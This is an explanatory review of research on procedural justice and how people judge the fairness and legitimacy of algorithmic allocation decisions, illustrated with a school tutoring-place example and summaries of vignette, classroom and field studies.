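# Procedural justice and the perceived legitimacy of algorithmic allocation decisions

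## What do "procedural justice" and "perceived legitimacy" mean?

Procedural justice is the fairness of a decision-making process, as distinct from the fairness of its result. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, first in courts and later in police stops, layoffs and tax offices. They have repeatedly found that people care how a decision was made as well as what it gave them. The same question now arises about computer programs that allocate scarce goods: do people care how the program decides, as well as what they receive?

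If a school has 40 places in a tutoring programme and 100 pupils want one, 60 will go without, however the head allocates the places. The head could leave the choice to the staff's judgment, apply a fixed rule such as lowest reading scores first, hold a lottery, or use an algorithm that predicts from past records which pupils would gain most. Researchers have surveyed parents about much the same choice. Using the predictive algorithm would be an example of algorithmic allocation, which is the distribution of a scarce good by a computed rule or prediction, with or without a human in the decision.

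Suppose a teachers' meeting and a lottery produce the same 40 names. Distributive justice, the fairness of who ends up with what, is the same for both. Procedural justice may differ a good deal, because the lottery gave every pupil a 40 per cent chance while the teachers may have favoured children they liked. Outcome favourability is how far the decision matches what a person wanted. A mother whose son got a place has a favourable outcome but may still think a weaker reader should have had it. What a person wants can also be unselfish, as when a teacher wants the weakest readers to come first.

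Decision acceptance is the willingness, stated or shown, to go along with one particular decision. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker or rule is entitled to decide and that they ought to follow it. Either can exist without the other. A father who thinks the list is wrong but has no time to fight it accepts the decision, but he may deny that the school was entitled to let a program choose, in which case he does not see the program as legitimate. Another parent may think the school was fully entitled to choose and still file a complaint about her daughter's case.

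### Two kinds of control

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began research on procedural justice by asking students to judge different ways of settling disputes. They sorted procedures by how much control the parties had over the evidence and arguments that reach the decision-maker (process control) and over the result itself (decision control). In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the first three decades of this work, MacCoun (2005) classifies familiar procedures by these two kinds of control. People who bargain keep both. In mediation, they give up some process control but keep decision control. In an adversarial trial, the judge decides but each side runs its own case. Before an autocratic official, the parties give up both kinds of control.

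When Thibaut and Walker described such procedures without words like "judge" or "lawyer", a strong majority of American students picked the adversarial one as the fairest. They would let someone else make the decision if they kept control of the hearing. *Procedure* (1976), by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues including Thibaut and Walker, widened the comparison to twelve procedures and to 128 students in each of North Carolina and Hamburg. The researchers expected students to prefer procedures that left more of the evidence to the parties and more of the decision to a third person. Real litigants also seem to think in these terms. *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures*, a survey of 413 people with civil cases in California, Oregon and Utah, found that they judged procedures largely by who had control, and that they preferred a third party to have it, with a lawyer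 speaking for them.

In the school example, parents who negotiate the list among themselves have decision control. Parents who write to the head before she draws it up have process control, which later researchers call voice. Voice is the chance to present one's views to the decision-maker, whether or not they influence the result. A lottery gives parents neither kind of control. A predictive algorithm uses only the inputs its designers chose, so a mother may have no way to report that her son spent exam week in hospital.

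Thibaut and Walker also recommended an inquisitorial process for disputes about the truth and an adversarial one for conflicts of interest. MacCoun finds this division hard to sustain in practice. The tutoring case shows why, because drawing up the list of 40 names involves both kinds of dispute. Which pupils would gain most is a question of fact, and a prediction can help answer it. But families have opposed interests in whether the largest gain should count for more than the greatest need.

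If all 100 families ranked the four methods, the school would need an aggregation rule, such as a voting rule, to turn many people's stated preferences into one decision. People can judge such a rule by the same standards as any other procedure, and they also have to consider whether the operator, the body that runs it, will apply the rule it announced.

### Leventhal's six criteria

Thibaut and Walker based their theory on courtroom disputes between two sides. Leventhal started from allocation, which is closer to the school's problem. In *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980), he proposed six criteria by which people judge whether a procedure is fair. The definitions in the table follow Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), an interview study of how Chicago residents judged the police and the courts.

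| Criterion | Meaning | In the tutoring case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | Two pupils with the same record get the same answer, this term and next |
| Bias suppression | The procedure keeps out favouritism and other outside influences | No teacher picks from a group that includes her own nephew |
| Accuracy | The procedure reaches decisions of objectively high quality | The test scores are current, and the pupils chosen do benefit from tutoring |
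| Correctability | People have a way to put right an unfair or mistaken decision | A parent shows that the record omits a long illness, and the school reopens the case |
| Representativeness | The people affected take part in the process | Parents and pupils state their concerns before the school settles the criteria |
| Ethicality | The process accords with general standards of fairness and morality | The school does not search family medical records, and it treats parents politely |

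No method on the school's list does well on all six. The lottery treats everyone alike and prevents favouritism, but it ignores need. Staff can take account of a sick parent or a recent move, but the same discretion lets them treat similar pupils differently. Tyler describes this trade-off in criminal sentencing, where magistrates who fit the punishment to the offender need room to sentence inconsistently. *Procedural Justice (1996)*, an article on the regulation of business, likens consistency to reliability in science and accuracy to validity. The comparison is useful for algorithms because a program that uses inaccurate attendance records will be consistent but inaccurate, making the same mistake about every pupil in the same position.

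The weight people give to each criterion is less settled than the list itself. Four early studies of Leventhal's criteria found that consistency mattered most. Tyler then interviewed 652 people who had recently dealt with the Chicago police or courts, and found that seven features independently contributed to their sense of a fair procedure: the authorities' effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance for representation, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and the absence of bias. Consistency was not among them, possibly because people could seldom observe it. Only a third of those interviewed knew of a similar recent experience among family, friends or neighbours. If so, the same difficulty applies to algorithmic allocation, because consistency is the clearest advantage of a computed rule over a committee, and a single applicant can hardly observe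 it. Tyler also found that the meaning of a fair procedure varied with the situation and not with the kind of person, so a ranking of criteria from police stops may not apply to a school.

Researchers also differ on what procedural justice includes. Tyler counted politeness as part of ethicality. *How do We Know When We are Treated Fairly? (2015)* treats politeness and respect as interpersonal justice, and candour and timely information as informational justice, both separate from procedural justice. Two surveys of "procedural justice" may therefore measure rather different things.

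### Why would procedure matter to anyone?

Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental answer, that people value fair procedures because they tend to produce fair results. People who must leave a decision to someone else therefore want to influence what the decision-maker hears. On this view, a mother values her letter to the head teacher because it may get her son a place at the school. If she learned that nobody who decides on places would read it, the letter should be worth nothing to her.

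In 1988, E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different answer, the group-value account. People depend on groups that can neglect, exclude or exploit them, so they look at how authorities behave for signs of their own standing in the group. In a later version, Lind and Tyler named three things people watch for: whether the procedure is neutral, whether the authority is trustworthy, and whether it treats them as people of standing. A head who listens to the mother shows her that her family matters to the school, and this has some value even if her son's name stays off the list.

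The two accounts make the same predictions in most ordinary cases, since a hearing usually offers both some influence and some respect. Their predictions differ when people can speak but cannot change the outcome, a situation that experimenters can create deliberately. They also differ on who will care about procedure. The group-value account predicts that procedure matters most to people who identify with the group the authority represents, a pattern that MacCoun finds in several studies. A family that already feels like an outsider at the school may therefore care mainly about whether it got the place.

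Lind and Kees van den Bos later added uncertainty to the explanation. Their fairness heuristic theory holds that people want to know whether they can trust whoever controls their future, and judge this from whatever information they have. A family that has heard only "no place" cannot tell whether the 40 chosen pupils deserved their places, so it relies on the procedure to judge the result. In laboratory experiments, voice made less difference when participants already knew what others had received. MacCoun thinks such conditions are probably the exception outside the laboratory, though he notes that nobody has measured how common they are.

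### How researchers measure perceptions

The most common tool is a rating scale. Tyler asked people how fair the procedures were and how fairly the authorities had treated them, on a four-point scale from "very fair" to "very unfair". He asked separately whether they had won or lost, whether the result was fair and whether they were satisfied with it. The answers were distinct but related. Favourable outcomes correlated with higher fairness ratings at an average of 0.34, and judgments of the result correlated with judgments of the procedure at 0.61 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A researcher who compares the winners under one method with the losers under another will therefore learn little about the methods.

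How people judge a procedure also depends on whether they know the outcome. MacCoun describes research by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people who did not yet know the outcome preferred procedures that promised them the best result, while people who did know it judged the procedure by how well it had treated them. Parents might therefore rank the four methods differently in September than after the list is posted.

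Choices and behaviour give firmer evidence than ratings, because people may have something at stake. In American federal courts that sent civil cases to non-binding arbitration, litigants could accept the arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. Lind and colleagues found that the decision to accept was more strongly associated with the perceived fairness of the procedure (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). Other behaviour is much less closely related to perceptions. When Tyler and Huo surveyed Californians about encounters with legal authorities, fair treatment had a coefficient of 0.32 for acceptance of the outcome but only 0.06 for a direct measure of compliance. They note that fear of punishment can also make people comply. A school could therefore be badly wrong if it used a high acceptance score to predict how many parents will appeal.

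All of those figures are correlations, and researchers disagree about the direction of cause between fairness and legitimacy. Tyler argued that fair procedures lead people to see an authority as legitimate, which leads them to accept its policies. James Gibson argued the reverse, that people who already regard an institution as legitimate call its procedures fair. In Gibson's survey data, the coefficient from procedural fairness to legitimacy was 0.42, the coefficient from legitimacy to acceptance was 0.15, and the direct link from fairness to acceptance was a negligible 0.05. Tyler and a colleague replied that a chain through legitimacy predicts a figure of about that size, since 0.42 × 0.15 is about 0.06. Their reply shows that Tyler's account is consistent with the data, but it doesn't rule out Gibson's. MacCoun concludes that cause almost surely runs in both directions.

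Experiments avoid part of this difficulty. In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to judge different descriptions of a decision. Half the parents might read that teachers chose the 40 pupils and half that an algorithm did, with everything else the same. Because assignment is random, a difference in average ratings larger than chance would produce comes from the text. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between options whose features the researcher randomises independently, such as who decides, whether parents can appeal, and whether the school publishes its criteria. The effect of allowing appeals is the percentage of options with an appeal that respondents choose, minus the percentage they choose of options without one, averaged over all the other features. If those figures were 58 and 42 per cent, the effect would be 16 percentage points. The average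 can hide a minority who feel strongly the other way.

Both designs record what people say about a described case, usually one in which they lose nothing. They also give respondents the facts, so someone who reads that the school applied its rule to everyone has no reason to wonder whether it did. MacCoun observes that artificial conditions cast doubt on whether a finding applies more widely but do not refute it, and he favours combining experiments with field studies that have different weaknesses.

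### Why perceived fairness is not proof of fairness

People can feel fairly treated by a procedure even when it doesn't change their outcome. MacCoun describes a settlement conference that a colleague observed, where the lawyers had agreed on terms without their clients. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that the client might refuse the terms because she had hoped for a proper hearing. So the judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and let her speak from the witness chair. She then agreed to the terms. Critics of procedural justice research fear that authorities could use courtesy and a hearing as an easy way to reconcile people to bad results on a large scale.

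Conversely, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that a system may satisfy a formal standard of fairness and still seem unjust to the people affected. One such standard is demographic parity, under which each social group receives places at the same rate. Parents who believe places should be allocated by need alone could reject a program that meets this standard exactly. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

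MacCoun proposes comparing beliefs with facts, which a researcher can do without first deciding what result would be just. If parents believe that their letters influenced the list, the researcher can find out whether anyone read them. If they believe that the school drew lots, the researcher can ask for evidence of the draw. Whether such evidence is available depends on the procedure's verifiability, which is the ability of participants or outsiders to check that the announced rule produced the result. Parents may have complete confidence in a private draw in the head's office even though neither they nor outsiders can verify it.

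## Does having a say make people accept a decision more readily?

People who had a say usually rate the procedure as fairer, even when speaking could not have changed the result. Whether they also accept the decision more readily depends largely on whether they believe someone listened, and this is hardest to convince people of when the decision goes against them.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990. They gave 179 students the same work goal. Some students gave their views before the experimenter set the goal, some gave them afterwards, and the rest had no say. On a five-point scale, students rated the procedure's fairness at an average of 2.43 when they had no say, 3.15 when they spoke after the decision and 3.70 when they spoke before it.

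Letting people speak when it was too late to influence the goal still produced more than half of the full gain (0.72 of 1.27 points), which fits the group-value account better than the instrumental one.

The further gain from speaking before the decision is harder to interpret, because the goal appeared to come down from 12 to 10 for students who did so. They may have liked speaking early, seeming to have influence, or getting an easier goal than they had expected. Lind and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. The students' sense of control over the goal accounted for only part of the effect of voice on perceived fairness, so both accounts seem to be partly right.

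People may also overestimate what speaking will get them. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, argue that having voice makes people think they will get what they want. In the school with 40 tutoring places, a mother may feel more confident about her son's chances after writing to the head. If the school surveys her before it posts the list, she will rate the process as fair partly because she hopes he will get a place.

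### When voice backfires

People who have had a say and still get a bad result can feel worse treated than people who had no say at all. The psychologist Robert Folger called this the frustration effect. Suppose the same mother writes every term and her son misses out every time. The school led her to expect that her letters would count, so each refusal looks like further evidence that nobody used them. If the school had never asked, she could have blamed bad luck or a rule that took no account of letters.

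The effect seems to depend on how much influence people think they have. In 2002, Derek Avery and Miguel Quiñones separated the opportunity to speak from the act of speaking. According to *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), Avery and Quiñones found that when speaking seemed to have little influence, people who did speak rated the procedure as less fair. This need not contradict the 1990 experiment, because those students spoke once, about a goal in a single study, and had no history of disappointment with the experimenter. Mixed results of this kind were already familiar by 1996, when Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues, in *Elaborating Procedural Fairness*, reviewed data that had called the role of voice into question.

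Refusing people a hearing also does harm, especially where they expect one. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which this expectation varied by situation and society. A school that has always consulted parents will therefore anger them if it stops. But a school that starts consulting parents and then ignores their replies may end up worse off than if it had never asked.

### Which signs of listening matter?

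A fairness rating doesn't show that someone accepts a decision, and few people affected by a public decision speak to the person who makes it. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2017), in *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, studied both problems in Sweden. In a vignette experiment with 975 people, they described politicians planning to make it easier for foreigners to stay in the country permanently. Respondents gave their own view of the proposal and guessed what most citizens thought. They then read that the politicians had either gone ahead with the plan or dropped it.

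The researchers also varied how the politicians had reached the decision. Some respondents read that there had been no significant public debate. Others read that the media and the public had debated the proposal and that the politicians had followed the debate closely. Another group read this and also that the politicians had explained their reasoning. The researchers compared the decision with each respondent's guess about public opinion to tell whether that person thought the politicians had followed the majority.

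The table shows how many points each kind of conduct added on scales from 0 to 10, after the researchers allowed for whether respondents got the decision they wanted. An asterisk marks estimates too small to distinguish from zero.

| What the politicians did | Seen as responsive | Willingness to comply | Trust in the politicians | Satisfaction with the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listened | +1.55 | +1.21 | +1.18 | +0.59 |
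| Listened and explained | +1.99 | +1.00 | +1.32 | +0.33* |
| Followed the majority | +1.09 | −0.06* | +0.18* | −0.21* |

Following the majority did not make people more willing to comply with a decision once the researchers accounted for each person's own preference. Without that adjustment, it appeared to add 1.36 points to willingness to comply. Respondents tended to think that most citizens agreed with them, so a decision that followed the supposed majority was often the one they wanted. People on the losing side were no more accepting of a decision when they thought the majority supported it.

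Listening helped, though much less than getting the preferred decision. Explaining as well added little. Respondents saw politicians who did both as more responsive, but were no more willing to comply. The experiment cannot show what an explanation does alone, because no group read about politicians who explained without listening. The politicians who listened had also presided over a lively public debate, while the others had acted with hardly any, so respondents may have been reacting to the debate rather than the listening.

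All the respondents read an explicit account of what the politicians had done, which left little room for dispute. Even so, those who disliked the decision rated the politicians 1.17 points less responsive than those who liked it. Esaiasson and colleagues expected more disagreement in real life, where citizens aren't given an agreed account. They found a suitable case in a dispute over schools.

In 2010, the council of a Swedish suburb proposed to save money by reorganising its schools, which would have affected nearly 700 children. Parents protested, about 500 people signed a petition, and after months of argument the council settled on a smaller reorganisation that gave about half of the protesters what they wanted. Researchers surveyed 214 of the people who had signed, before and after the decision. Beforehand, 95 per cent had a negative view of the proposal. Afterwards, 47 per cent were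 satisfied with the new policy.

These parents had all dealt with the same politicians over the same months, but the satisfied ones rated the politicians about 1.7 points more responsive than the dissatisfied ones did, after adjusting for their views before the decision. The satisfied parents' satisfaction with local democracy also rose, while the dissatisfied parents' hardly changed. The compromise was a concession to the protesters, but the half who gained nothing from it gave the council little credit.

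To protect the parents' privacy, the researchers did not record whose children would have to move, so they used satisfaction with the decision as a substitute. But feeling heard may have made parents more satisfied, rather than the other way around. In the vignette experiment, the researchers assigned the decision at random, and losing still made politicians seem less responsive, so the outcome probably explains at least some of the effect.

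### Does a hearing before a machine count?

If a hearing matters because someone in authority takes an interest, a hearing before a computer program should be worthless. But people may still value one, because earlier research found that they apply social habits to computers even though they know these habits make no sense there. For example, they rate a computer more favorably when the computer itself asks for the rating than when a person does, and they respond well to its flattery.

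Chen and colleagues tested this with stories about court cases. In September 2020, they recruited 1,710 Americans, who each read one story about a man seeking a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every story. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

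At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. According to the story, the algorithm could then assess his credibility and emotions. In stories with an interpretable decision, the algorithm followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor counted and what would have happened if one had been different. In the other stories, the process was too complex to describe in simple terms. Respondents rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

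Participants rated algorithms 0.47 points lower than humans on average, a difference called the human-AI fairness gap. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.31. When the bail story was repeated with 5,086 people in March 2021, the gap was 0.58 points, a hearing added 0.29 and interpretability added 0.30.

In the second experiment, an algorithm that held a hearing and reached an interpretable decision scored about the same as a human judge who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". A human judge who does both still scores higher than the algorithm, so the argument for offsetting is strongest where officials are too busy to do either. For example, parents might prefer a program that uses their letters over a head teacher who decides without reading them, but still like a head teacher who reads the letters best of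 all.

The results also suggest that a hearing may improve ratings less when the decision-maker is a machine. In the first experiment, a hearing raised the rating of human decision-makers by 0.47 points and of algorithms by 0.13. In the second, the increases were 0.36 and 0.23. The difference between humans and algorithms was not statistically significant in either experiment, and the researchers conclude that people do not regard a hearing before a machine as meaningless. That seems right, but the increase was smaller for algorithms both times, and a modest disadvantage for the machine would fit the data well.

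To find out why the algorithms scored lower, the researchers asked respondents how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would have felt that he had a good chance to make his case. In the second experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, thoroughness for 27 per cent, understanding for 12 per cent and voice for only 2 per cent. On this evidence, people rated the algorithm lower mainly because they doubted that it would get the answer right, even though the story had told them that it predicted "to a very high degree of accuracy". The researchers infer that the gap could shrink, or even reverse, where algorithms turn out to be more accurate.

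That inference is uncertain because it assumes that nothing else influenced both the respondents' beliefs and their fairness ratings. The researchers adjusted for general trust in legal authorities, but someone who dislikes computers might rate the algorithm low on every question. Perceived accuracy would then seem to explain a low fairness rating that was actually caused by the dislike.

Ratings depended more on the kind of case than on whether a human or an algorithm decided it. When a human decided, the mean rating was about 3.6 for the camera dispute, 4.6 for bail and 5.0 for sentencing. The researchers suggest that people may trust public courts more than private arbitration, though they did not set out to test this. The gap between human and algorithm was much the same in all three stories, although the researchers had thought that algorithms might do worse where the stakes were high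 and the decision called for moral judgment.

Voice could work differently in allocation. John's refund takes nothing from any other customer, but in the tutoring case, a letter that moves one child onto the list moves another off it, and parents who write well have an advantage. People might welcome a hearing for themselves but resent one for everyone else. The experiments also covered only the United States and predate the wide use of conversational chatbots. A hearing might now seem quite different if the program asks sensible questions instead of transcribing a speech.

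### Helping to design the algorithm

An operator can ask people in advance what the algorithm should take into account, instead of hearing each applicant. For example, parents could discuss whether a long illness should raise a child's priority, without knowing whose child would benefit. This gives them a say in the rule itself, unlike a letter to the head about their own child. It also avoids favouring parents who write better letters.

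Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, tried a version of this at Kiva, an American non-profit through which people make small loans to borrowers around the world. Most lenders put in $25 at a time. Kiva uses a recommender system, a program that selects which loans each lender sees, and borrowers whom lenders never see are less likely to get their money. The program therefore helps to allocate lenders' limited attention among borrowers.

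Between December 2024 and June 2025, the researchers held three workshops, each with two one-hour sessions, with nine Kiva employees from five departments. The employees described times they had worried about fairness at work and listed the factors involved. They then considered what Kiva should show a new lender with no lending history, and what it should recommend by email to existing lenders. The researchers used their answers to draw up measures that staff can use to monitor the system and argue about trade-offs. Some of the measures concern the process or how people are treated, because the researchers found that the usual statistical comparisons of who gets what left out much of what worried the staff.

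The researchers chose employees because employees will decide what Kiva changes. Those who work with borrowers or local lending partners know a good deal about their concerns, but no borrower took part. Leventhal's criterion of representativeness requires more than that, because employees who speak for borrowers may be wrong about what borrowers want. The researchers asked which kinds of justice to measure and how, not whether borrowers would accept the recommendations more readily.

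Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues describe focus groups in which the people affected helped produce fairness measures for social media posters and dating app users. Lee and colleagues, who study how to divide resources within groups, have argued for giving people some control over the result as well.

In any large scheme, only a few people can take part in the design, and everyone else just hears that they did. The Swedish vignettes suggest that hearing this can still help, because respondents responded more favourably to politicians who had listened, even though none of the respondents had spoken to them. But those respondents had the researchers' word that the politicians had listened. Parents who hear from the school that "parents were consulted" have only the school's word, and by then most of them will know whether their own child got a place. The few who did take part may understand the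 rule better and accept it for that reason, or they may feel more frustrated when it leaves their own child out.

### Can an empty hearing buy acceptance?

If people feel more fairly treated after speaking about a decision that is already final, an operator could win acceptance with a comment box that nobody reads. The psychologist Ronald Cohen raised this objection in the 1980s, arguing that those who control an unequal division can offer the people who do badly from it participation instead of a better share. MacCoun discusses the same worry as false consciousness, in which people sincerely believe that an unfair procedure is fair.

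Automation makes the worry more pressing, because a hearing takes up a judge's time while a program can easily receive any number of statements. Chen and colleagues accept that their proposal is open to misuse, for example by an operator who holds long hearings that never affect the machine's decision and gives soothing but untrue explanations.

An experiment with human authorities gives some support to the objection. In *How do people react to negative procedures?* (2005), an experimenter expressed a bias in favour of another participant. The bias produced the most negative reactions, but only among people who had no opportunity to speak. A chance to speak apparently made people less sensitive to open favouritism, which would benefit a dishonest operator.

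People sometimes notice when a hearing is a sham, as the frustration effect shows, but this is weak protection. The students in 1990 gave their opinions after the experimenter had set the goal, and they still rated the procedure as fairer than students who had no say. Losers' suspicions can't be relied on to expose a sham either. In Sweden, people who disliked the result doubted that politicians had listened, whether or not they had. People who liked the result were easily satisfied, so an operator who ignored everyone would arouse little suspicion among the winners.

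Another reply is that a hearing can have value even if it cannot change the decision, provided that the operator is honest about this. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum argues that litigants' satisfaction matters even though feeling fairly treated is not the same as being fairly treated. A head teacher does not deceive a mother by telling her that the list is final and then asking for her view of it. This answers the charge of deception better than it answers Cohen. The mother may go home content and stop pressing the school to pay for more tutors, who might have helped her son more than any hearing.

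Defenders of automated decisions can point out that human officials also hold hearings that have no effect on the outcome. Chen and colleagues quote the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who thinks the proper question is whether AI judges are at least as fair as human ones. Whether a hearing influences the decision is easier to test with a program than with a person. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan observes that nobody can reliably test a human judge for racial bias by having the judge decide the same case twice with only the defendant's race changed. With a program, the same method would show whether hearings matter, because a tester could run each case with and without the applicant's statement and count how often the result changes. If it never changes, the hearing has no influence, whatever applicants believe. But applicants cannot run this test unless the operator gives them, or someone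 they trust, access to the program.

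## How much can a fair procedure do for people who lose?

On average, a fairer procedure does little to make people accept a decision that went against them. It may do more for their trust in the institution that made the decision, though the evidence for this is weaker. The school with 40 tutoring places will disappoint 60 families whichever method it uses, so it matters how much a better method would help.

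Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, argue that earlier researchers expected too much of fair procedures because they studied each step between procedure and reaction separately. In 2009, they surveyed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that changed the actual procedure, and only three of those measured decision acceptance. None compared how strongly a procedure affects perceived fairness with how strongly perceived fairness affects people's reactions.

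### How procedure and outcome combine

In their model, the actual procedure affects how fair people think it was, and perceived fairness affects whether they accept the decision. The outcome affects acceptance directly, because people are readier to accept a decision they wanted, and indirectly, because they rate a procedure as fairer when it gives them what they wanted. A parent whose child got a tutoring place will tend to think better of the school's method than one whose child missed out, even though the method was the same.

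The researchers estimate a procedure's effect on acceptance by multiplying the strengths of the links between them. If a better procedure raises perceived fairness by 30 points on a 100-point scale, and each extra point of perceived fairness goes with 0.4 points more acceptance, the better procedure raises acceptance by only 12 points. Someone who studied either link alone would overestimate this effect.

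Their first experiment shows how the calculation works. The researchers asked 312 adult travellers at Gothenburg's central station whether they would support a ban on religious symbols in their local schools. Participants then read that the municipality had decided for or against the ban, either by referendum or through expert administrators. They rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. The figures below put both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

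The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285 compared with a decision by experts. A rise in perceived fairness from the bottom of the scale to the top was associated with a rise of 0.378 in acceptance. The estimated effect of the referendum on acceptance through perceived fairness was therefore 0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108. The estimated direct effect of the procedure on acceptance was −0.011, too small to distinguish from zero, which brings the total effect to 0.097.

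Getting the preferred decision raised acceptance directly by 0.323. It also raised perceived fairness by 0.196, which added another 0.074 (0.196 × 0.378) to acceptance. The total effect of the outcome was therefore 0.397, about four times the effect of the procedure. On these figures, a person who lost a referendum would be 30 points out of 100 less willing to accept the result than a person who got the decision they wanted from experts.

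The link between perceived fairness and acceptance is the least certain part of the evidence. The researchers could randomly assign people to a procedure but not to a belief about it, and someone already resigned to a decision may call the process fair for that reason. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that assuming a one-way effect is probably too simple. But the estimate of the procedure's total effect doesn't depend on this assumption, because it compares people who were randomly assigned to read about different procedures.

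The model also explains why procedure can look so important in surveys of people who have been through a decision, such as the American litigants who went to arbitration. People's ratings of fairness partly reflect whether they won, so these surveys overstate what a court could gain by improving its hearings.

### Real money in Swedish classrooms

Esaiasson and colleagues made 27 comparisons of this kind, 18 with vignettes and nine in classrooms. Fifteen were between different methods of deciding, such as a direct vote and a decision by experts. The other 12 were between better and worse versions of the same method, or between versions that political theorists argue about, such as secret and open voting.

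In the classroom experiments, the researchers gave 33 Swedish high school classes an average of about $290 each. Each class had to donate the money to Doctors Without Borders or keep it for a party. Students stated their preference, usually discussed the choice for about 20 minutes, and then stated their preference again. The class then decided by a randomly assigned method. Unlike the people reading vignettes, these students would see the winners and losers at school the next day.

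The table shows some of the results, along with results from a later vignette experiment on a random sample of Swedish adults. An asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish from zero.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect of procedure on acceptance | Effect of preferred outcome on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum or experts, ban on religious symbols | 312 adults | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Referendum or experts, ban on religious symbols | 97 political science students | 0.175 | 0.368 |
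| Class vote or representatives, real money | 240 high school students | 0.071 | 0.155 |
| Discussion or none before experts decide, real money | 118 high school students | 0.015* | 0.177 |
| Unbiased or biased vote, real money | 210 high school students | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| Referendum or local council, ban on begging | 1,001 adults | 0.024* | 0.416 |

Esaiasson and colleagues summarise the effect of the outcome as "consistently about twice as strong" as that of the procedure. The gap in their own figures is much larger. A ratio of about two fits only three of the 27 comparisons. The simple average effect across all 27 is about 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure, or roughly eight to one. The procedure had a detectable effect on acceptance in only seven comparisons. The average is a rough guide, because the comparisons differ in size and some share participants, but the summary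 still understates the researchers' case that the outcome matters more.

In the classroom experiment on discussion, students who could discuss the money before experts decided rated the process 0.166 higher for fairness than students who could not, but they were hardly any more willing to accept the decision. The rise in perceived fairness that Lind, Kanfer and Earley found in 1990 likewise does not by itself show that people became more willing to accept decisions.

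Losing also seems to have bothered students less in the classrooms than in the vignettes. The outcome effect averaged about 0.21 in the nine classroom comparisons and 0.39 in the vignettes. Among other students who only imagined the choice between charity and a party, the effect was above 0.5, although each of those two comparisons had only about 60 participants. People may overestimate how much losing would bother them, or students may have minded less after hearing their classmates' reasons. But the procedure did not help more when real money was at stake, and its average effect there was only about 0.02.

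The largest procedural effect in the classrooms came from something close to cheating: in some classes, the experimenters sided with the option that had lost the first vote and made the students vote again. Students were 0.135 more willing to accept the decision when nobody interfered in this way. Most of the other comparisons were between methods that a reasonable person could defend. Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that a "decent democratic authority" has little to gain from improving on what it already does, but an authority that starts manipulating its own procedure could still lose a good deal of acceptance.

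Esaiasson and colleagues found no evidence that a better procedure helps losers more than winners. Many researchers expect it to, since winners have little reason to ask how a decision was made. If it did, the averages above would understate the benefit to losers.

In *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, Arnesen reports similar results from two survey experiments on the general population. Arnesen expected a favourable outcome and influence over the decision each to increase perceived legitimacy, and the two to interact. Respondents who got the outcome they wanted found the decision much more acceptable, but having influence over it generally made no difference. Arnesen takes this as support for the idea that citizens prefer not to be very involved in political decisions. Respondents may instead have wanted influence only as a way to get the outcome they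 preferred, so that it mattered little once they knew the outcome.

### When an algorithm hands out the goods

These Swedish experiments concerned policies that apply to everyone at once. Most research on procedural fairness has studied decisions about individuals, such as refusing someone a building permit, and Esaiasson and colleagues warn against applying results from one kind of decision to the other. Algorithmic allocation is usually closer to a decision about individuals, as with the school's list, where one named child gets a place and another is refused.

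In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested individual allocation with 929 adults in Germany. Each participant entered preferences in four imaginary cases, in which an AI system would allocate tasks at work, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. The researchers told participants that 40 other people were taking part and showed a countdown while the system supposedly waited for the others. There were no other people and no working AI system. In two of the four cases, chosen at random, participants got the option they had asked for.

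The researchers also varied how much they told participants about the system. One group saw no explanation. Another read a short list of the factors the system had weighed, such as experience and preferred tasks. A third saw a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences. The researchers expected the short list to work best, especially for people who missed out.

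They reported the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a model with an effect than a model without it. They treated a factor above 100 as extreme evidence for an effect and one below 0.2 as conclusive evidence against it. The factors for getting the preferred option exceeded 10¹⁵⁰ for perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system, while those for the level of explanation were 0.003 or less. The outcome therefore almost certainly mattered, and the explanations probably did not. The factors do not measure how large the effect of the outcome was, so a reader cannot compare them with the Swedish ratios.

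Explanations helped losers no more than winners, with Bayes factors of 0.013 or less for any difference. Given the same amount of explanation, the same person rated the AI system's procedure as fairer when it gave them what they wanted. Participants were also more accepting when they saw the task as mechanical rather than as one that called for human qualities, but this view increased acceptance more when they had won.

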